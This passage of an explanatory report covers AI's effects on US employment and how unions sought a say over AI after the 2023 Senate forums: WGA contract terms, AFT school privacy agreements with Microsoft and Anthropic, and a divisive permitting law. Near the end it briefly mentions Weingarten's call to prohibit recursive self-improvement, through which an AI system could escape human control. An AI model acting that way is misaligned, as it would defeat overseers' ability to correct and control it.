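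In *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the effect on jobs depended on which kind of AI companies built. He distinguished AI that replaces workers from "pro-worker" AI that helps them do harder tasks. For example, an electrician could use pro-worker AI to diagnose a rare fault from records of similar cases. Acemoglu expected companies to favor replacement because of pressure to cut costs. He estimated that automation had caused 50 to 70 percent of the growth in wage inequality between US demographic groups since 1980.

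Atkinson objected that inequality fell in the 1950s and 1960s, when productivity grew fastest. Acemoglu's statement contains a reply: in those decades, new machines came with new tasks and training that made workers more valuable. The two also disagreed about taxes. Acemoglu calculated that companies and workers together paid 25 to 30 percent in tax on labor, compared with about 5 percent on equipment and computers. Atkinson answered that companies could deduct wages immediately but had to spread deductions for machinery over several years. This difference in timing does not refute Acemoglu's estimate of the overall tax.

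Their deepest disagreement was about whether replacing workers is bad. Atkinson imagined an insurance company that uses AI to process claims and cuts its staff by 10 percent. The workers suffer, but millions of customers pay slightly less. He argued that Congress should therefore welcome such uses and give displaced workers better unemployment insurance and training. His argument is much stronger if Congress provides that help, and he complained that the existing system failed the people who needed it most.

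Gaspard wanted much more preparation, including shorter working hours to spread jobs among more people and guaranteed jobs in the worst-hit areas. He compared the Great Depression, when about a quarter of workers were unemployed, with a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that 30 percent of working hours could be automated by 2030. Automating 30 percent of hours would not necessarily eliminate 30 percent of jobs, because employers can give workers other tasks in the time AI saves.

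Atkinson did agree with the unions that employers should involve workers when introducing AI, because workers often know things that make it work better. That was close to Liz Shuler's main request in September. But he worried that unions would use their influence to block any AI that eliminated jobs. Schumer ended the forum by saying that government needed to create guardrails "to prevent job displacement", the goal Atkinson had just argued against.

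### What had happened to jobs by 2026

Economists had far more evidence by June 2026, when Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a Senate committee that research now included randomized trials, natural experiments and large surveys. A trial can measure how much faster someone works with AI, but not how many people their employer will want next year, which requires employment data.

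So far, AI's overall effect on US jobs looks small and negative. Economists at Goldman Sachs (2026) estimated in April that AI had reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year, or around 190,000 jobs in total, and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. The jobs figures are net of those AI added in occupations where it helps workers. This effect is close to what Atkinson expected and far from Amodei's 20 percent unemployment. It does not yet support Altman's prediction of "far more" jobs, although he set no date.

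Executives reported larger cuts. In a Morgan Stanley survey reported by Lichtenberg, about 1,000 executives in five countries said AI had reduced their workforces by a net average of 4 percent over 12 months. The survey covered only the sectors where AI was most advanced, so the figure does not apply to whole economies. Executives may also blame AI rather than admit that sales are weak, and Mills Rodrigo noted that employers had begun using AI to justify cutting labor costs.

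Investors were particularly worried about young people. Lichtenberg wrote that at a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2026, they most often asked one of the bank's analysts what their children would do. Hyams had told senators in 2023 that jobs with many workers aged 16 to 24, such as food service, were generally less exposed to AI. But he added that people tend to move into more exposed work by mid-career, so a young person's first job may be safer than the career they hope to have. Retraining, which Shuler, Accenture and Atkinson all supported, mainly helps people who have a job or have lost one, and does less for those who have never been hired.

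Forecasts of larger losses depend heavily on timing. In January 2026, Goldman's economists estimated that AI could automate 25 percent of all US work hours (Fortune, 2026). Later that year, they expected it to displace 15 million US workers, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*. They thought this would add less than one percentage point to the unemployment rate at its peak if the losses were spread over ten years and most displaced workers found new work within a year.

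The effect on unemployment depends on how quickly the jobs are lost. If 15 million people lost their jobs over ten years, or 1.5 million a year, and each took a year to find another, those out of work at any one time would make up about 0.9 percent of a labor force of 170 million. If the same 15 million losses came over three years, the figure would be nearly 3 percent.

The evidence on productivity was more encouraging for the employers. Lichtenberg wrote that by March 2026 some economists, including Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Jason Furman of Harvard, saw AI's influence in national productivity figures. Accenture had told senators that AI could raise productivity by as much as 40 percent, a gain that would take about 17 years at 2 percent annual growth.

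Higher productivity would not guarantee higher pay. Acemoglu had warned that the gains from automation would not go directly to workers. Lichtenberg reported a similar forecast from Morgan Stanley's analysts, who expected high-income households to spend more as their investments rose in value, and middle- and upper-middle-income households, whose jobs were most exposed to AI, to spend less. Their forecast is a model projection and concerns spending rather than wages.

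## Whether workers gained a say over AI after 2023

After the forums, workers could gain a say over AI mainly through a law passed by Congress, a union contract with an employer, or a union agreement with a company that develops AI. So far the unions have won binding terms through contracts and agreements, but these cover few workers or deal with matters other than jobs.

### What the senators recommended

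Schumer closed the workforce forum with a position close to the unions', saying workers should be "front and center" in the development and deployment of AI. He concluded that government should create guardrails to prevent job displacement and protect workers' rights, invest in technical education, and support immigration by people with technical skills. He left with "some degree of optimism" that AI could benefit workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Must Have Voice in AI, Schumer Says* (2023).

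In their May 2024 roadmap, Schumer and his three co-hosts, who made up the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, gave more support to the conclusions about education and immigration than to the one about guardrails. They encouraged legislation on retraining and asked committees to consider better immigration rules for skilled workers. On displacement, they encouraged only "exploration" of possible solutions and a policy framework. The workforce section does not mention workers' rights, collective bargaining, surveillance or a right to appeal to a human.

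In their roadmap, the senators encouraged efforts to consult unions, along with employers, developers and civil society, as companies build and introduce AI. The roadmap was not binding, but they could have used it to recommend a bill requiring consultation. They were much more specific about funding, asking for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense. The most concrete idea in the workforce section was a bill to have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure how many jobs automation eliminates and creates. That data would help settle arguments about displacement but would not give workers any influence over it.

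In its reply, the AFL-CIO praised Schumer for including unions in the forums, then asked for "real guardrails on AI deployment" and more collective bargaining, according to AFSA's *AFL-CIO Emphasizes Role of Unions in AI Future Amid New Senate Framework*. AFSA, a union of school administrators, seems to confuse the roadmap with the framework Schumer announced in June 2023, but the AFL-CIO's praise for the forums shows that it was writing after them.

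Since then, Congress does not appear to have enacted any of the workplace protections the unions requested. Members were still introducing bills about AI's effects on workers in the second half of 2026. In August, Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced one meant to guard against mass unemployment. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported that in October Senator Ron Wyden proposed doubling the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped.

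Senator Mark Kelly's bill had the most visible union support. It would create a federal trust fund for workers and communities and make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into it, according to Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Weingarten and Teamsters president Sean O'Brien both endorsed the bill in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) and said it would bring workers to the table. But it would mainly pay for training and a stronger safety net, and workers could benefit from both without having any say in whether an employer adopts AI.

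### The construction law that divided unions

In late 2026, Congress passed a major law affecting the AI industry, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The law makes it easier to build power plants, transmission lines and data centers, according to *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform* (McIntosh, 2026). It shortens federal environmental reviews and gives opponents less time to challenge a project in court. It also requires data centers to pay the transmission and infrastructure costs created by their electricity demand. None of the provisions McIntosh lists gives workers a say over AI in their jobs.

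Martin Heinrich, one of the four forum hosts, introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act with Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island (Kinsey, *Trump signs "BAAJA" bill featuring sweeping federal reforms*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill by 62 to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Most Democrats voted against it. Trump signed it on 3 December (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

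Unions were divided over the bipartisan permitting reform bill. The AFL-CIO, the Teamsters and the building trades unions supported it, but McIntosh lists the National Education Association, the West Coast dockworkers' union and the Association of Flight Attendants among its opponents. Johnson (2026), in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA*, a post on a climate advocacy blog, adds National Nurses United and several public employee unions. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill* (2026) left out the unions that opposed the bill when it described a fight between labor unions and clean energy companies on one side and environmental and tribal groups on the other.

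The group that had met senators in November 2023 was divided over the bill. Austin Keyser's electrical workers supported it, and Bonnie Castillo's nurses opposed it. The flight attendants' union, which belongs to both the CWA and the AFL-CIO, was also opposing its own federation.

The building trades gain work from AI because data centers and the power plants that supply them have to be built. In *Boilermakers Union applauds passage of Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the International Brotherhood of Boilermakers welcomed the jobs this construction would create for skilled workers. An electrician gets paid for wiring a data center whether or not the AI inside it later replaces an accountant. Nurses and flight attendants get none of that construction work, and their employers may use AI to manage them or do some of their tasks. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating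 the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) found the same division in September, with the building trades already benefiting from the data center boom while other unions sought protections.

But the opponents argued mostly about issues other than AI in the workplace. In the letters Johnson published, the dockworkers objected to data centers on public land and to limits on courts' power to halt projects with faulty environmental reviews. Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' president, complained that the bill would let rich companies override local residents. She wanted Congress to start again in January with minimum standards for "good, safe jobs" and negotiations that gave workers and communities a real voice.

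Other critics thought the AI industry would get too much from the bill and give too little in return. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) called the bill a "backdoor bailout" and its protections for electricity customers "token". Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) warned of "forever permits" for data centers. Johnson claimed the bill put tens of thousands of federal jobs at risk and that the data centers it encouraged threatened millions more. The second figure depends on how employers use AI, which a permitting law does not determine.

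The AFL-CIO can support more data centers and still want stricter rules for the AI that runs in them. But Nelson counted the AI lobby among the bill's biggest supporters. If she was right, the federation helped the industry get something it wanted and, judging by the bill's main provisions, received construction work in return but no protection for people who have to work with AI.

### What the writers' contract secured

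Stiehm's union did better by bargaining. Two weeks after she spoke at the first forum, the WGA ended its strike with a contract that included terms on AI. According to the guild's magazine, Written By, a studio could not force a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT and had to tell writers if any material it gave them came from AI.

The most important term concerned pay. Without it, a studio could have generated a rough script with AI and then hired a writer to improve it for a rewrite fee, which is lower than the fee for an original script. Under the contract, AI output did not count as literary material. A studio therefore could not pay a writer the lower fee for working from an AI draft, and the draft could not count as source material when the guild decided who got credit. Studios could still use AI, but they had less to gain from using it to avoid paying for a first draft.

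The contract also required studios to meet the guild about their use of AI. By 2025 the guild had met every major studio and had seen no evidence that the studios were generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on AI material. The terms may have deterred them, but the software may also not have been good enough yet for them to want to use it, or the guild may have missed some uses.

Stiehm's complaint about AI companies copying scripts was harder to address. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they pay for, so the guild had to press their chief executives to "come off the sidelines" and defend that copyright. The guild also endorsed a federal bill that would make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Stiehm had told senators that bargaining could not solve everything, and it did not resolve consent and payment for training.

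### Agreements with AI companies

Some unions have gone directly to the companies that make AI. The agreements differ considerably in what they require:

| Agreement | What the company agreed to do | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO and Microsoft, December 2023 | Share information about AI with unions and seek workers' views on its development | Consultation |
| AFT and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Help fund an academy for teachers | Training |
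| Building trades and OpenAI, March 2026 | Work with the unions on AI training | Training |
| AFT and Microsoft, September 2026 | Follow binding rules for AI products in schools | Privacy and safety |
| AFT and Anthropic, November 2026 | Follow binding rules for AI products in schools | Privacy and safety |

The AFL-CIO's partnership with Microsoft came closest to the early consultation Liz Shuler had requested at the first forum. Microsoft also agreed on a framework for staying neutral when AFL-CIO unions tried to organize workers.

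The school agreements are much stricter. *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (Gecker, 2026) reports that Microsoft may not sell student data or use it for advertising, and may train AI on it only under a narrow safety exception. The company may not offer students AI companions or features designed to make them emotionally dependent, and it must submit to outside audits. *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) adds that a human must review AI decisions and that Microsoft must report a data breach within 72 hours. If Microsoft breaks the rules, a school district can cancel its contract and seek damages.

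It is less clear how many districts get these protections automatically. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said they would apply to every district the company worked with from 1 November, even if the district did nothing. The text of the agreement, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), only requires a company to offer the protections to districts that ask for them. Anthropic's version covers its existing agreements with districts, according to Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026).

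The agreement also lasts only two years unless both sides renew it, and it excludes general-purpose products not designed mainly for education. A teacher who plans lessons with an ordinary office AI assistant might therefore have no protection under it, even if the school pays for the software.

The ban on using data to train AI gives teachers some protection as workers, since it covers educators' data as well as students'. But none of the terms that Gecker, Gioino and Modan report deals with layoffs, class sizes or pay, so a district could follow them all and still use AI to employ fewer teachers.

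Even so, the AFT won binding promises from AI developers, which the WGA could not get from a contract with studios. The AFT had an advantage because Microsoft wants to sell to schools. The company signed during a backlash, just after the country's two largest districts, New York City and Los Angeles, had stopped many or all of their students from using AI for a year. A union whose employers are less valuable customers would find such promises harder to win.

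### The case for working with the companies

OpenAI hosted a conversation between Weingarten and Sean McGarvey, the president of North America's Building Trades Unions, in which McGarvey explained why he works with the company (OpenAI, *Building an AI-Ready Workforce*, 2026). McGarvey comes from the painters' union. Thirty years ago, he said, its contracts still required brushes and rollers, although spray machines had existed for more than 20 years. Non-union companies used the machines to paint more wall with fewer people. Union contractors lost bids to these companies, and the union lost members.

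McGarvey concluded that unions should adopt new technology and become the best place to learn it. The building trades have more than 1,600 training centers. Members have a strong reason to use them because their contracts include no paid holidays or vacations, so they earn money only when a contractor needs their skills. He said that when work was scarce in the early 1990s, a member might wait six weeks for a job while someone far lower on the union's list waited only three days because the contractor needed a certified welder.

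The painters' story is a good argument against banning a tool that competitors can use freely. It applies less well to the writers, whose contract covers every major studio, so no big rival can gain an advantage by ignoring the AI rules. It also applies only when the new tool still needs a worker, as a spray machine does. Training cannot save a job if AI does all of it. McGarvey recognized this problem, describing a 47-year-old graduate with two children and student loans whose job disappears and who can find nothing at similar pay. He complained that government had no plan for such people.

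Weingarten's reason was that teachers had to understand a technology their students were already using. She said some school systems had introduced tools that failed on the first day, while others had tried to keep AI out and left teachers far behind their students. She said 1,200 people had signed up for one of the academy's webinars. But she reported much less trust among the nurses and college staff her union represents, because they were already seeing displacement.

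Critics could object that the AFT takes money from companies it should be scrutinizing. Gecker put the academy's funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at $23 million. Microsoft and Anthropic are the only companies that have signed the school standard, and OpenAI said in September that it looked forward to signing. The agreement calls the standard a "seal of excellence", so the union is in effect endorsing its donors' products. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, feared that schools would treat good privacy rules as a reason to use AI. He did not accuse the union of being compromised, but said the agreement avoided the question of whether AI belonged in classrooms at all.

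Weingarten can reply that she also invited Google, which had not committed itself by September. She said the union had chosen its partners, not the other way around. Her public positions are better evidence of independence. Gioino reported that in May 2026 Weingarten called for a ban on AI that elementary school students use directly and on companion chatbots for children under 16. AI companies would lose customers under both proposals. The money may still affect what the union negotiates about, which so far has been privacy and safety more than jobs.

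Neither leader thought partnerships could replace laws. Weingarten told OpenAI's audience that companies "will do what companies do" and that government had to set limits and deal with displacement.

### Shuler and Weingarten in 2026

Shuler promised at the National Press Club to hold politicians of both parties accountable for whether they stood with "workers or big money". She presented an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers, in which 95 percent said employers should not use AI to hire, fire or set pay, and 94 percent wanted employers to tell them if AI was monitoring them.

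Those figures come from an advocacy group, but such large majorities suggest that the demands of 2023 were popular with more than union leaders. The second demand is also modest, since an employer could meet it by sending a notice. Shuler said that until Congress acts, unions will use bargaining and strikes to win small victories where they can. She advised journalists worried about AI to form a union, which is sensible advice for a newsroom but does little for the large majority of workers who have no union and may not get one soon.

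On 1 December, Weingarten (2026) went much further in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, calling for an immediate pause on developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems if they could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. The pause would last until enforceable, independently verified safeguards were in place. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities and could escape human control.

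At the first forum, Musk and Eric Schmidt had raised such dangers, while Weingarten had argued that safety rules would help AI spread. In 2026 she still expected AI to help teachers, nurses and scientists, but she now thought that some systems were too dangerous to build under current rules, partly because people inside the AI companies were saying so. She was also worried about the AI industry's debts, because a crash could damage her members' pensions. Her union had asked the Treasury secretary in September to investigate those debts.

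She made her call on the day the House passed the construction bill with the AFL-CIO's support. She said the AFT should keep working with companies that accept binding safeguards, and did not propose ending its partnerships. She offered the school standard as an example of the commitments she wanted from the whole industry. She asked government to stop companies from developing more powerful products because a school district can only refuse to buy them.
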